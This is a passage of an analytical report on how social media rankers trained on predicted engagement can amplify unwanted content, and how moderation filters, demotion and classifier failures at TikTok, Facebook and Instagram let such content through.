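Suppose an engineer gives the toy model captions as well as viewing records. A new video arrives with a caption promising a cure for diabetes. The model converts the caption into numbers, which lie close to those of other miracle-cure videos, so it can estimate who will finish the video before anybody has watched it.

The label is still 1 if the user finished the video and 0 if not, and training still adjusts the numbers to reduce the same loss. That loss does not depend on whether the cure works or whether the operator's content policy forbids the claim. With a good enough language model, the system might even distinguish videos that promote the cure from videos that debunk it. The two kinds attract different viewers, so the distinction would improve the system's predictions, and it could show each kind to the people most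 likely to finish it.

A system can therefore have either information about meaning or a goal that concerns meaning without the other. For example, a ranker could serve a goal that concerns content without processing any content, if it received only data about behaviour and learned from survey answers to predict which posts people will call "bad for the world".

Operators can also add judgments about content after the prediction. Brown gives a simplified ranking score that counts a predicted like as 1, a comment as 3 and a share as 10, then subtracts 10 times the probability that the post is clickbait, with similar penalties for fake accounts and low-quality news. Ignoring viewing time, a post with a 30% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a comment and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.46 points. A 5% probability of clickbait subtracts 0.50, which makes the total negative.

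The clickbait probability estimates whether a post is clickbait rather than what the user will do, and someone at the company decided to count it in the score. Brown calls the part of the sum made of engagement predictions the core ranking algorithm and the whole sum the full ranking algorithm. EPIC's claim that nobody directs the machine to understand or care describes the core algorithm much better than the full one.

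"Blind to the meaning" is too strong as a general description of these systems. It fits the ranker that X published in early 2026 fairly well, although that ranker does use the author's identity. It does not fit Twitter's 2023 ranker or, by TikTok's own account, TikTok's system. The weaker claim, that the machine has no goal concerning the content it selects, is true of the prediction models in all three designs when every training label comes from recorded behaviour. It fails to the extent that companies train on surveys or include content classifiers in the score.

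A ranker that can process language would also weaken an operator's excuse that it didn't know it was recommending banned material. An operator whose ranker works only from ID numbers needs a separate system to find out that a video promotes a fake cure. If the ranker already represents that fact and uses it to find willing viewers, the operator has the information but hasn't used it to lower the video's score.

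## Why ranking by predicted engagement can favour unwanted content

A ranker that optimises only for engagement can favour hate speech or fake cures even if it has no information that identifies them as such. This can happen if people react even somewhat more to such posts than to others and the feed has room for only a small share of the available posts.

### A small edge grows at the top

In a hypothetical example, an operator has 1,000 candidate posts for one user, 20 of which are unwanted under its own policy. The predicted engagement scores of the 980 ordinary posts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The unwanted posts' scores have the same spread but a mean of 1. The two groups overlap enough that a random ordinary post outscores a random unwanted one about 24% of the time.

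If the feed shows every post that scores above some cut, the average results over many such pools are as follows.

| Cut | Ordinary posts shown | Unwanted posts shown | Unwanted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| 1 | 155.5 | 10.0 | 6% |
| 2 | 22.3 | 3.2 | 12% |
| 3 | 1.32 | 0.46 | 26% |

Unwanted posts are about six times as common in the feed as in the pool at a cut of 2, and thirteen times as common at a cut of 3. Their share of the feed rises with the cut because a bell curve thins out faster further from its centre. An unwanted post is 7 times as likely as an ordinary one to clear a cut of 2, and 17 times as likely to clear a cut of 3. Real feeds are about this selective. X scores a few thousand candidates to serve 35 posts, which would put its cut between 2 and 3.

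This calculation does not use the label "unwanted". Kitten videos with the same advantage would gain just as much. Narayanan's example is online advertisements showing earwax or toenail fungus. Hardly anyone clicks on any given advertisement, so if 0.1% of people click on a disgusting one out of morbid curiosity, the software counts it as a success, with no record of how the other 99.9% felt.

The result depends heavily on how much more engaging unwanted content is, and the edge of 1 standard deviation used here is an assumption. With an edge of 0.2 standard deviations, unwanted posts would make up 3% of the feed at a cut of 2 and 4% at a cut of 3.

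### Zuckerberg's curve

The best-known answer comes from a November 2018 note on content moderation by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, excerpted in the TechCrunch article *Facebook changes algorithm to demote “borderline content” that almost violates its policy* (2018). Zuckerberg wrote that the closer a post comes to the line of what Facebook allows, the more engagement it attracts on average, even from people who later say they disliked it. He said the pattern held in almost every category, including revealing photos that stopped short of nudity and offensive posts that stopped short of hate speech. He also said it held "no matter where we draw the lines", so banning more content would shift the advantage to the posts nearest the new line rather than remove it.

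Zuckerberg's remedy was to train software to detect borderline posts and reduce their distribution, more steeply the closer they came to being prohibited. In the worked model, subtracting 1 from the score of each unwanted post would return such posts' share to 2% at every cut. Zuckerberg wanted to go further and have provocative posts reach fewer people than mild ones, giving creators a reason to stop making the provocative ones.

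The evidence Zuckerberg published was thin. His note refers to "our research" and includes two sketched graphs, but gives no sample, no definition of engagement and no figures for how steeply it rose. The Verge (2018) called the chart "completely non-scientific". Bloomberg's *Facebook changes algorithm to reduce viral posts* (2018) reports that on a call with reporters the day the note came out, he was more cautious, saying that people "seem to engage" more with content near the line. The following April, Facebook's *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) still described the company as "working to understand" such content.

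The graph may also combine how often the feed showed posts with how people reacted to them. Zuckerberg expected engagement with borderline posts to fall once Facebook distributed them less. This suggests that he was plotting total engagement, which depends on both. If so, Facebook's own ranking could have caused part of the rise. The curve ends at the policy line, so it covers content that Facebook allows but would rather show less, and doesn't include banned posts that slipped through.

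YouTube disputes the pattern, saying in its blog post *On YouTube's recommendation system* that it has seen no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average than other content. As an example, it says that people upload far more videos claiming the Earth is flat than claiming it is round, but that the flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. This comparison has the same weakness as Zuckerberg's graph, because YouTube demotes borderline videos and views depend partly on recommendations.

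An average is also the wrong measure for a personalised feed. Suppose unwanted posts in the worked model had the same mean as ordinary posts (0) but a standard deviation of 1.5, because they bore many people and strongly engage a few. They would still make up 8% of the feed at a cut of 2 and 26% at a cut of 3. YouTube reports that borderline content satisfies "only a very small portion of viewers", which is compatible with a ranker that identifies those viewers and shows them a lot of it.

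Better evidence has come from outside the companies. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. The extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. A post or comment counted as toxic if software predicted that at least three in ten raters would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people from a discussion. This removed about 7% of what the group would have seen. An index of engagement combining time, reactions, posts, advertising views and other measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations.

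The same researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18% over the average, although they earned nothing for doing so.

These results support the direction of Zuckerberg's claim. They do not provide the missing numbers for his curve, because rudeness is not the same as closeness to a policy line, and much of what the extension hid probably broke no rule.

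Facebook's remedy has since changed. Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025) records that in October 2023 the company replaced its general guideline on borderline content with "a personalized ranking approach". In July 2025 it removed fourteen more guidelines, including those on sensationalist health content and on posts with suspicious virality. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025), the company now makes borderline content less visible "for those who prefer not to see it". This could still counteract the curve if Meta learns that preference from settings or surveys. But if Meta infers it from clicks, people who click on borderline posts against their better judgment will keep getting them.

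### Impulse and reflection

Zuckerberg's remark that people engage with posts they later say they dislike is puzzling if a click signals approval. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) offer a mathematical explanation in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the platform to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, though the guest hoped someone would take the bowl away.

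In their model each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the authors treat its preferences as what the user really wants. After each post, system 1 carries the user on to the next with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness". Only when system 1 is indifferent can system 2 decide to leave. System 2 gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. Time on the platform costs W per post, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected length of a session, in posts, is then

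T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected net value to the user is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the posts the user wanted, and the second covers those seen after the user would have preferred to stop. The second term adds to the session's length but subtracts from its value.

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, a session with no moreishness (p = 0) lasts 5 posts and is worth 5 to the user. At p = 0.5, it lasts 6 posts and is worth 4. At p = 0.8, it lasts 9 posts and is worth 1. The platform could also have reached 9 posts by offering content that held the user's considered interest for longer (q = 8/9, p = 0), and that session would have been worth 9. A platform that sees only session length cannot tell the two 9-post sessions apart.

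If p rises above 5/6, the value becomes negative. System 2 foresees this and stops opening the app. Engagement therefore climbs to 10 posts and then drops to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to people who quit "cold turkey". In this example, engagement peaks at the level of moreishness where the user gets no net value.

The authors assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy. The platform fails because it measures their happiness by their behaviour, so changing its motive or business model would not fix the problem. The authors do not conclude that engaging content is bad. In another of their examples, posts that leave users wanting more are also more valuable, and engagement and value rise together up to a point.

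The model is purely theoretical and relies on simplifying assumptions, including that posts are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that users correctly foresee how much a visit will be worth to them. It also concerns what users want, which may differ from what the operator's policy allows. For example, a harmless puzzle game can be moreish, and someone may, on reflection, value a banned conspiracy video.

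The survey experiment on toxic posts found that people reacted differently to hate and profanity. They found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and there was suggestive evidence that they wanted more money to read further posts like the hateful one than to read further neutral posts. Profanity had no significant effect on how much money they wanted, and they found the profane post more entertaining than its cleaner counterpart. A ranker trained on whether people open the comments could promote both kinds of post.

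### Feedback from the feed's own output

So far the pool of posts and users' reactions have been fixed, but in a working system both respond to the ranking.

The ranking model trains on how people responded to posts that earlier versions of the model ranked high enough to be shown. A post that nobody saw leaves no record, so if the model was wrong to rank it low, the error may never be corrected. A post near the top gets extra clicks because of its position, and a model that doesn't account for this would treat those clicks as a sign of appeal. Engineers know about both problems, and according to Narayanan, platforms try to separate the effect of position from real interest and deliberately show some unfamiliar content to see how people respond.

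Left uncorrected, this loop favours whatever gets ahead early, which could just as well be a cookery video as a hoax. It needs some initial tilt before it will favour unwanted content in particular. One possible tilt is that the people who react most have unusual tastes. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a model of this case. It rests on these assumptions:

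- Articles and users each have one of five political positions, from extreme left to extreme right.
- Users arrive one at a time, see a ranked list and click on one article. They are more likely to click on articles near the top and on those that match their own politics.
- After clicking, a user may also "highlight" the article, which stands for liking or sharing it. Users with extreme views do this more often.
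- A click adds 1 point to an article's popularity, and a highlighted click adds 1 + η points. With full personalisation, left-wing, centrist and right-wing users each have a separate ranking that depends only on their own group's behaviour.

The researchers first checked the behavioural assumptions on 432 people in the United States. Moving up one place raised an article's chance of a click by about 9%, so the top article of ten was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the last, other things being equal. About half of the users at the two extremes highlighted what they clicked on, compared with 30% to 40% of the rest. When η is 100, a click is worth 51 points on average if the user highlights half the time, and 36 if the user highlights 35% of the time. Extreme users therefore influence the ranking more, even if their favourite articles are no more engaging to anybody else.

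The team then let 1,534 people interact with live rankings. One version counted only clicks and was the same for everybody, while the other was fully personalised and set η to 100. In the personalised version, left-wing and right-wing users clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrist users' clicks did not change significantly.

The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for highlights together, so it cannot separate their effects. In simulations, each had an effect, and that of personalisation was larger. The ranking also used past popularity rather than learned predictions, and every participant had to click on something. "Extreme" here describes the news outlet's politics, and a platform may not object to such outlets. The finding shows a mechanism that would favour content a platform says it does not want wherever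 the users most eager to react happen to like that content.

In the other loop, the people who make content respond to what gets attention. Narayanan notes that US politicians became less civil on social media after learning that uncivil posts got more attention, and quotes a former social media producer on Fox News's strategy of posting divisive content to attract comments. Neither the politicians nor the producer needed to know how the ranking worked, because they could see which posts did well.

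When creators adapt to the ranking, they change the pool of candidate posts. If the number of unwanted posts among the 1,000 candidates doubled from 20 to 40, their share above a cut of 2 would rise from 12% to 23%. But their amplification relative to the pool would fall slightly, from 6.2 times to 5.6, because the pool would contain more of them. A study that uses the pool as its baseline would miss the harm the ranking did by encouraging people to make such posts.

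Ordinary users also adapt to what they see. When the browser-extension experiment reduced the amount of toxic content people saw, the average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, relative to the mean. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe toxicity as contagious. The finding implies that showing users more toxic content will increase the amount available to rank later.

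### When the effect should be weak or absent

The selection effect works in reverse for unwanted content that people find dull. If unwanted posts had a mean of −1 in the worked model, they would make up about 0.1% of the feed at a cut of 2, far below their 2% share of the pool. Much spam may be like this, and so may flat-earth videos for most viewers. Filtering before ranking, which a later section covers, also lets fewer unwanted posts through, although those that pass the filter keep their ranking advantage.

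Strong negative weights can also cancel the advantage that unwanted content gains from predicted engagement. At the weights X published in August 2026, a post that is 4 percentage points more likely than another to get a reply gains 0.20 points. If it is also 0.1 percentage points more likely to get a report, it loses 0.234 points and ends up with the lower score. This works only where people who dislike a post tell the platform. In a survey of 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Predictions of negative reactions also differ by user. Someone who enjoys hate speech is unlikely to report it, so the penalty is smallest for the people most receptive to it.

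Ranking for long-term retention could also remove the effect, if unwanted content eventually drives people away. This is the companies' main defence. If it is correct, the selection effect is a mistake that companies have a commercial reason to fix.

### Do disgusted users leave?

YouTube makes the argument in most detail. Its surveys show that most viewers do not want borderline recommendations and that many find them upsetting. When it demoted "salacious or tabloid-type content", watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with having no limits. Many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline videos, so YouTube says it loses revenue each time somebody watches one. Meta (2023) took a similar position in written answers to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, saying that its goal was "certainly not" to give people the most provocative content and that it would not consider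 a team successful if the team's changes increased both engagement and problematic content.

YouTube's own figures also show that its ranking system did not make the correction by itself. After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70%. By then, the system had used watch time for seven years and had added surveys of viewers' satisfaction. Even if YouTube had a long-term interest in showing less of this material, people had to add a separate classifier to act on it.

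The browser-extension experiment tests the argument more directly, and the result goes against the companies. If toxic posts drove people away, hiding them should have increased use. Instead, people in the treated group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9.2%, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. If only one platform hid toxic posts, its users might therefore spend more of their time on rival platforms. In their May 2026 revision of the paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still concluded that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and increasing engagement.

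One objection is that any interference with a well-tuned feed reduces its use. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), replacing a personalised feed cut time on the platform by 35%. The researchers reply that an earlier Facebook experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources without changing how much time people spent there. Their survey experiment, which involved no personalised feed, is also evidence that toxicity itself affects engagement. This is a reasonable answer, though six weeks is too short to rule out that people would have left over a year or two. The extension also worked only on desktop computers and hid only text, so on YouTube it tested the effect of comments more than videos.

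A longer study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), had mixed results. It tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Most of the rankings promoted or added constructive posts, and one also lowered toxic ones. Together, they reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 on X. Because these results combine all five rankings, they do not isolate the effect of removing bad content. However, they suggest that a less hostile feed need not reduce usage, and that the effect may differ between platforms.

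The advertising part of the defence is hard to assess. Many advertisers complained about Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and the average price of a thousand advertising views there fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023, but had risen to $2.23 by 2024. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues take this as anecdotal evidence that advertisers may not respond much to toxicity.

The retention argument is probably right about some content and some users, such as the content in YouTube's tabloid test and people who delete an app in disgust. But Facebook's first "bad for the world" model reduced visits, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Even where the argument is correct, the Kleinberg model suggests that a company might not notice. Users in the model stay longer and longer as the feed gets worse for them, until they quit, so a test that ends before they quit will favour the worse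 feed.

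## How moderation and ranking interact, and where unwanted content gets through

A company that ranks by predicted engagement needs a second system if it wants its content policy to shape the feed. EPIC argues that operators need separate moderation algorithms because their ranking algorithms do not choose posts by their message. Moderation combines rules that people write, software that estimates whether a post breaks them, and staff who check some of the results. How much unwanted content reaches users depends on moderation, the ranker and how the two are connected.

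### Where each check acts

In sworn declarations, the companies say the first check happens before ranking. According to Davila, Meta first filters out "problematic items" such as objectionable sexual images. YouTube recommends only videos that it has not removed for breaking its guidelines, and TikTok keeps videos that violate its rules out of the pool for its For You feed. Other checks can happen later.

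| Step | When it acts | What happens to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Before ranking, or later if the operator finds a violation | It disappears for everyone |
| Limits on recommendation | When the system gathers candidates | It stays up, but feeds do not suggest it |
| Demotion | When the ranker computes scores | It gets a lower score |
| Final visibility check | After ranking, as at X | It drops out of the finished list |
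| Human review | Often after people have seen the post | A reviewer may order any of the above |

Most of these steps rely on a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a post breaks a particular rule. A classifier typically learns from posts that people have labeled as breaking the rule or not, whereas the ranker learns from users' behavior. The operator then sets thresholds for acting on the estimate. It might automatically remove posts above 95%, and demote those between 60% and 95% or send them to a reviewer.

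Lowering the threshold for removal catches more unwanted posts but also removes more ordinary ones. In a pool of 1,000 posts, 20 of them unwanted, suppose that removing every post scored above 95% catches 12 unwanted posts and 1 ordinary one. Removing every post scored above 60% might catch 18 unwanted posts, but if it also caught 5% of the ordinary ones, the operator would delete 49 posts that broke no rule, and almost three-quarters of its removals would be mistakes. A mistaken demotion does less damage than a mistaken removal, so an operator can use a lower threshold for demotion.

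Meta uses several of these steps for teenagers on Instagram. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report on the app's safety tools, quotes a policy under which Meta removes content that breaks its rules, hides sensitive or mature content from teenagers even when somebody they know posted it, and avoids recommending a broader set of posts. Posts in this broader set can still reach teenagers who follow the account that posted them.

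### A filter in front of the ranker

The worked model of the selection effect had 980 ordinary posts and 20 unwanted ones, and the unwanted posts had predicted engagement 1 standard deviation higher on average. If a filter runs before the ranker and catches 90% of the unwanted posts, 2 remain. For simplicity, this assumes the filter removes no ordinary posts.

| Cut | Unwanted share of the feed, no filter | Unwanted share of the feed, 90% filter |
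|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 26% | 3.3% |

At a cut of 3, the ranker raises the share of unwanted posts from 0.2% of the filtered pool to 3.3% of what the user sees, which is more than their 2% share before filtering. The filter is still worth having, because at every cut it removes nine-tenths of the unwanted posts that would otherwise have appeared. But an operator that checked only the filtered pool would report a rate of 0.2%, while its users saw 16 times that.

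The filter would have to catch 94% of the unwanted posts to bring the share at a cut of 3 down to 2%, and more than 99% to bring it down to 0.2%.

The calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to miss dull posts and engaging ones. If creators learn to disguise their most engaging material, the posts that get through will be more engaging than average. With an edge of 1.5 standard deviations instead of 1, the 2 remaining posts would make up 9% of the feed at a cut of 3. Reviewers who concentrate on popular posts would lower that share, but only after many people had seen those posts.

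The effect of demotion also depends on how many unwanted posts the classifier detects. If it detects only 10 of the 20, and the operator subtracts 1 from the scores of those 10 without removing any, unwanted posts still make up 15% of the feed at a cut of 3. The classifier would have missed nearly all the unwanted posts in that feed, so a harsher penalty would barely reduce their share.

### What TikTok's filter missed

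Some figures for a real filter became public by accident in October 2024. Kentucky's attorney general had sued TikTok and redacted parts of the complaint so poorly that reporters could copy the hidden text. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports on the material, which the American broadcaster NPR reviewed before a judge sealed it.

The documents describe moderation in rounds, usually starting with software that flags pornographic, violent or political content. Human moderators look at a video in later rounds only if it has reached a certain number of views. On an app built around a recommended feed, this presumably means that the ranker largely determines which of the videos missed by the software moderators examine. The view threshold also means that viewers see a missed video before moderators do. A TikTok study found self-harm videos that had passed 75,000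 views before the company identified and removed them.

TikTok also measured what it called leakage. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* explains this as content that violates the company's guidelines but that TikTok does not remove or moderate. The rates were:

- 30.36% for leading minors off the platform
- 33.33% for sexual solicitation of minors
- 35.71% for normalising paedophilia
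- 39.13% for physical abuse of minors
- 50% for glorifying sexual assault of minors
- 100% for fetishising minors

These are by definition failures of the filter, and in the worst categories its success rate is far below the 90% in the worked model. However, the reporting does not give the sample sizes, which may have been tiny. The first four rates match 17 out of 56, 1 out of 3, 5 out of 14 and 9 out of 23, and the last could come from a single video, though larger samples could produce the same percentages.

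Leakage also measures the share of violating content that gets through, not its share of views. A category could have a leakage rate of 50% and still account for only one view in a million. Estimating how often users saw such videos would require knowing how many were uploaded and how the ranker treated those that got through. The 75,000 views show that some self-harm videos spread widely, but not whether the ranker gave them more reach than similar videos that broke no rule.

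According to ABC News, TikTok staff described the company's public moderation metrics as "largely misleading" in an internal message because the metrics left out the content that TikTok had missed. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) alleged in a June complaint that TikTok knew its automated and human moderation failed to find and remove violating content.

Some unwanted content got through because people at TikTok had decided not to enforce the published policy in full, not because the classifier or ranker malfunctioned. Internal policy documents said that TikTok "allows" certain content involving disordered eating, drug use, dangerous driving or gore, much of which its public guidelines prohibit. TikTok often left such videos up but kept them out of For You or gave them a lower priority. Kentucky also alleges that the company let some popular creators of "high value" break the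 rules.

TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. The age of the evidence is a limitation, because the documents do not show how well TikTok's filter works in late 2026. Many are undated in the filings, and RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that some of the dated ones were from as recently as May 2022.

### Posts that Facebook and Instagram had already flagged

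A filter can also identify a post correctly and then fail to act on it, as happened at Facebook for months. The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* described an internal report in which engineers called the fault a "massive ranking failure". In October 2021 they noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Facebook should have demoted these posts, which outside fact-checkers had already reviewed, but views of them rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks but came back repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

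Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) dates the fault to 2019, two years before anyone noticed an effect. Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months* reports that Facebook's systems also failed to properly demote nudity, violence and Russian state media.

According to the internal report, the fault exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". That figure seems to count views from feeds in which the demotions might not have worked. It does not mean that half of what people saw was harmful. Meta acknowledged a software bug, but its spokesman Joe Osborne said that The Verge had "vastly overstated" it and that the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on problematic content, as TechHQ reported.

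In this case the classifiers and fact-checkers worked, at least for the posts they had flagged, but the demotion step failed. The ranking models may have behaved as usual. If the fault switched off all demotion, the 30% rise in views implies that demotion normally reduces views by about 23%, which is a fairly mild penalty. But the fault may have switched off only some demotions, in which case the normal effect is larger.

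The episode is evidence that posts Facebook wanted to suppress did better when the ranking system did not demote them as usual. It does not establish that ranking by engagement favoured them, because the comparison is with a feed that deliberately demoted them. The 30% rise could have occurred even if the ranker gave misinformation no advantage over other posts.

Instagram's failure in February 2025 was shorter and more conspicuous. Around 26 February, users began to report a stream of violent videos in Reels, the app's short-video feed. Duffy's *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* describes videos of people being beaten or killed, many of which Instagram had labelled "sensitive content". PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025) reports that some came from accounts with names such as "PeopleDyingHub"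 and some had millions of views. It also reports that the videos reached people who had chosen the strictest setting for sensitive content.

Meta apologised on 27 February for an error that caused some users to see Reels that "should not have been recommended". It did not explain the error or say how many people it affected.

Instagram had labelled many of the videos, so the failure must have come after detection. The ranker's part in it is unknown. If the error only removed a block on labelled videos, the ranker itself ranked them above everything else it could have shown, which would strongly support EPIC's causal claim. If the error raised their scores directly, the episode is little evidence of how the ranker normally treats gore. EPIC cites the episode as an example of output that companies cannot control and "must frequently disavow", but a single fault cannot show how often such failures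 happen.

The videos also existed independently of the fault. CBS News found that gore remained easy to find on Instagram after the fix, and identified more than 600 accounts that posted real violence as short meme videos between February and April 2025. Gambling sites, pornography agencies and other advertisers that Meta bans paid such accounts to carry their promotions. The accounts' videos drew millions of viewers, though CBS's count does not separate recommended views from followers' views. Meta removes especially graphic content but allows some violent material that raises awareness, so the accounts probably held a mixture of prohibited and permitted videos.

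### Tests of Instagram's Teen Accounts

Instagram introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024, with the strictest sensitivity setting as the default. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety executive, tested the app's protections in March 2025. In June and July, he and researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy, an academic group, tested them again. They set up new accounts for fictional teenagers, left the default settings on, and checked each feature at the start and after two weeks. They rated a feature red if it no longer existed or if a user could get around it in under three minutes.

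Of the 47 features they tested, 30 got a red rating, 9 worked with serious limitations, and 8 worked as Meta had described. All eight features for sensitive content were red. Instagram's recommendations to the test accounts included graphic sexual descriptions, Reels of people falling to their deaths, and content that promoted self-harm. Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* reports that in a separate trial that spring, all five new Teen Accounts also received recommendations of sexual content.

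Fairplay says its report does not measure how often teenagers see such content. The tests therefore show that the filter let material through, but not that the ranker favoured it. Fairplay suggests that Instagram was showing the test accounts various categories of harmful content to gauge their interest. That would fit the way platforms explore a new user's tastes, but the testers could see only the recommendations, not the reason for them.

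In one of the searches, a tester misspelt "starve myself". Meta's AI assistant recognised the search as related to eating disorders, but the results on the same screen suggested accounts with eating-disorder content. Instagram evidently had software that could interpret the query, but its search recommendations did not use it.

Internal documents also point to problems with the classifiers. Horwitz reported for Reuters that safety staff had warned within the previous year that Meta had not maintained its automated detection of eating-disorder and self-harm content. Because a ranker cannot act on a label that the classifier has not attached, the company could not reliably avoid promoting such posts to teenagers.

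Meta called the report misleading and said that teenagers with these protections had seen less sensitive content. According to Hutch Post, it also objected that the testers had marked features down for lacking things Meta had never promised. For example, a tool for hiding comments worked as described but did not let users say why they had hidden one. This objection is fair for some of the ratings, but it is weaker for the sensitive content results, because Meta had promised to limit what the app recommends and the test accounts still received sensitive content.

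The researchers later extended the approach to Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In a summary published by the Social Science Research Council, they report that 51 of 86 advertised child-safety features across the four platforms were broken, missing or buried too deep in the settings for a child to use. The OECD's *AI-Powered Child Safety Features on Social Media Platforms Fail to Protect Minors* (2026) lists the findings as an AI incident. Many of the features concern messages or time limits, so the total is not a failure rate for feeds.

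Other material gets through because the policy permits it. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story, describes a Meta study of 1,149 teenagers in the 2023–24 school year. Researchers sampled what the teenagers saw over three months. Meta's existing screening tools could not detect 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers, because the tools screened for rule violations and most of this content broke no rules.

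The 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram saw more posts that focused on bodies or disordered eating. Such posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the other teenagers. The ranker may have steered these posts towards vulnerable teenagers, or those teenagers may have sought them out. Meta's researchers said they could not establish the direction of causation. In either case, a filter for prohibited content would have changed little.

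### Are moderation and personalisation separate?

In the California case, the companies argued that moderation and personalisation are too intertwined to separate. California and its supporters say they are distinct steps. EPIC argues that a company could stop using behavioural data in its feed without changing its moderation, citing a *Declaration of Serge Egelman, Ph.D* that the state filed in an earlier round of the litigation. Davila agreed that the steps can be separated, relying largely on the companies' own declarations.

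The state's description fits the removal stage of the pipelines well. A classifier that deletes hate speech before ranking can work the same way for every viewer. If engineers took viewing history out of the ranker, the classifier would still delete the same posts.

Demotion is harder to separate from ranking than removal is. Davila places both in the initial stage, and the operator may well label the post then, but a lower priority has no effect until the ranker computes a score. The size of the penalty is also meaningful only relative to the rest of that score. In Brown's example, a clickbait penalty of 0.50 points was enough to push a post down the ranking. If the company replaced the engagement predictions with a popularity rating from 0 to 100, the same penalty would hardly matter. Staff could choose a new penalty, so the two parts can be separated with some work, but they are not the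 "entirely separate processes" that EPIC describes.

EPIC's brief cites Zuckerberg's note on content moderation as treating moderation and the maximisation of engagement as independent. But in the same note, his remedy for borderline posts was to reduce their distribution, which changes what the feed shows because of a judgment about content.

Moderation also uses information about users' behaviour. Under TikTok's view threshold, whether a human moderator examined a video depended on its popularity. Meta now demotes borderline posts only for people who prefer not to see them. If it infers that preference from what they click on, then without behavioural data it would have to demote the posts for everyone or ask users to choose a setting. In that case, this is probably the best technical example for the companies' side. EPIC notes that SB 976 restricts using personal data to select posts,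 but not to remove them. Demotion falls between the two.

A platform can build judgments about content into its ranking without going through moderation. According to the Kentucky complaint, an internal TikTok report found that the For You feed contained a high volume of "not attractive subjects", and the company then changed its algorithm to show fewer of them. If the allegation is accurate, TikTok used its ranking to apply a preference about who appeared on screen, separately from its guidelines on what users may post. Removing only the behavioural data from such a system would leave that preference in place.

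## What company documents and testimony show

Published code and outside tests don't show what a company knew about the content its ranking favoured, or what it did once it knew. Internal documents and sworn testimony show some of this. EPIC infers from banned content in feeds that people in the company "lack control" over what the software selects. That inference is weaker if staff saw the problem, had a change available that would reduce it, and left the setting alone. But such a case would support EPIC's causal claim that the pursuit of usage leads the software to select this content, particularly if staff kept the setting because changing it would have reduced usage.

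Much of the public record on Facebook comes from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Her lawyers gave internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and, in redacted form, to Congress, and a group of news organisations obtained the redacted copies. Because a critic chose the documents and reporters chose what to quote, the published material probably contains more warnings than reassurances. A memo also records its author's view, which colleagues may have disputed. But the employees were writing for each other rather than for a court, and they had data that no outsider has.

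### "Meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour contact between friends and relatives over content that people consumed passively. He cited research that found passive viewing was worse for well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second motive that Facebook publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less of their own material, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

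Facebook measured the success of the change in points for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI:

- A like earned 1 point.
- An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5.
- A significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30.

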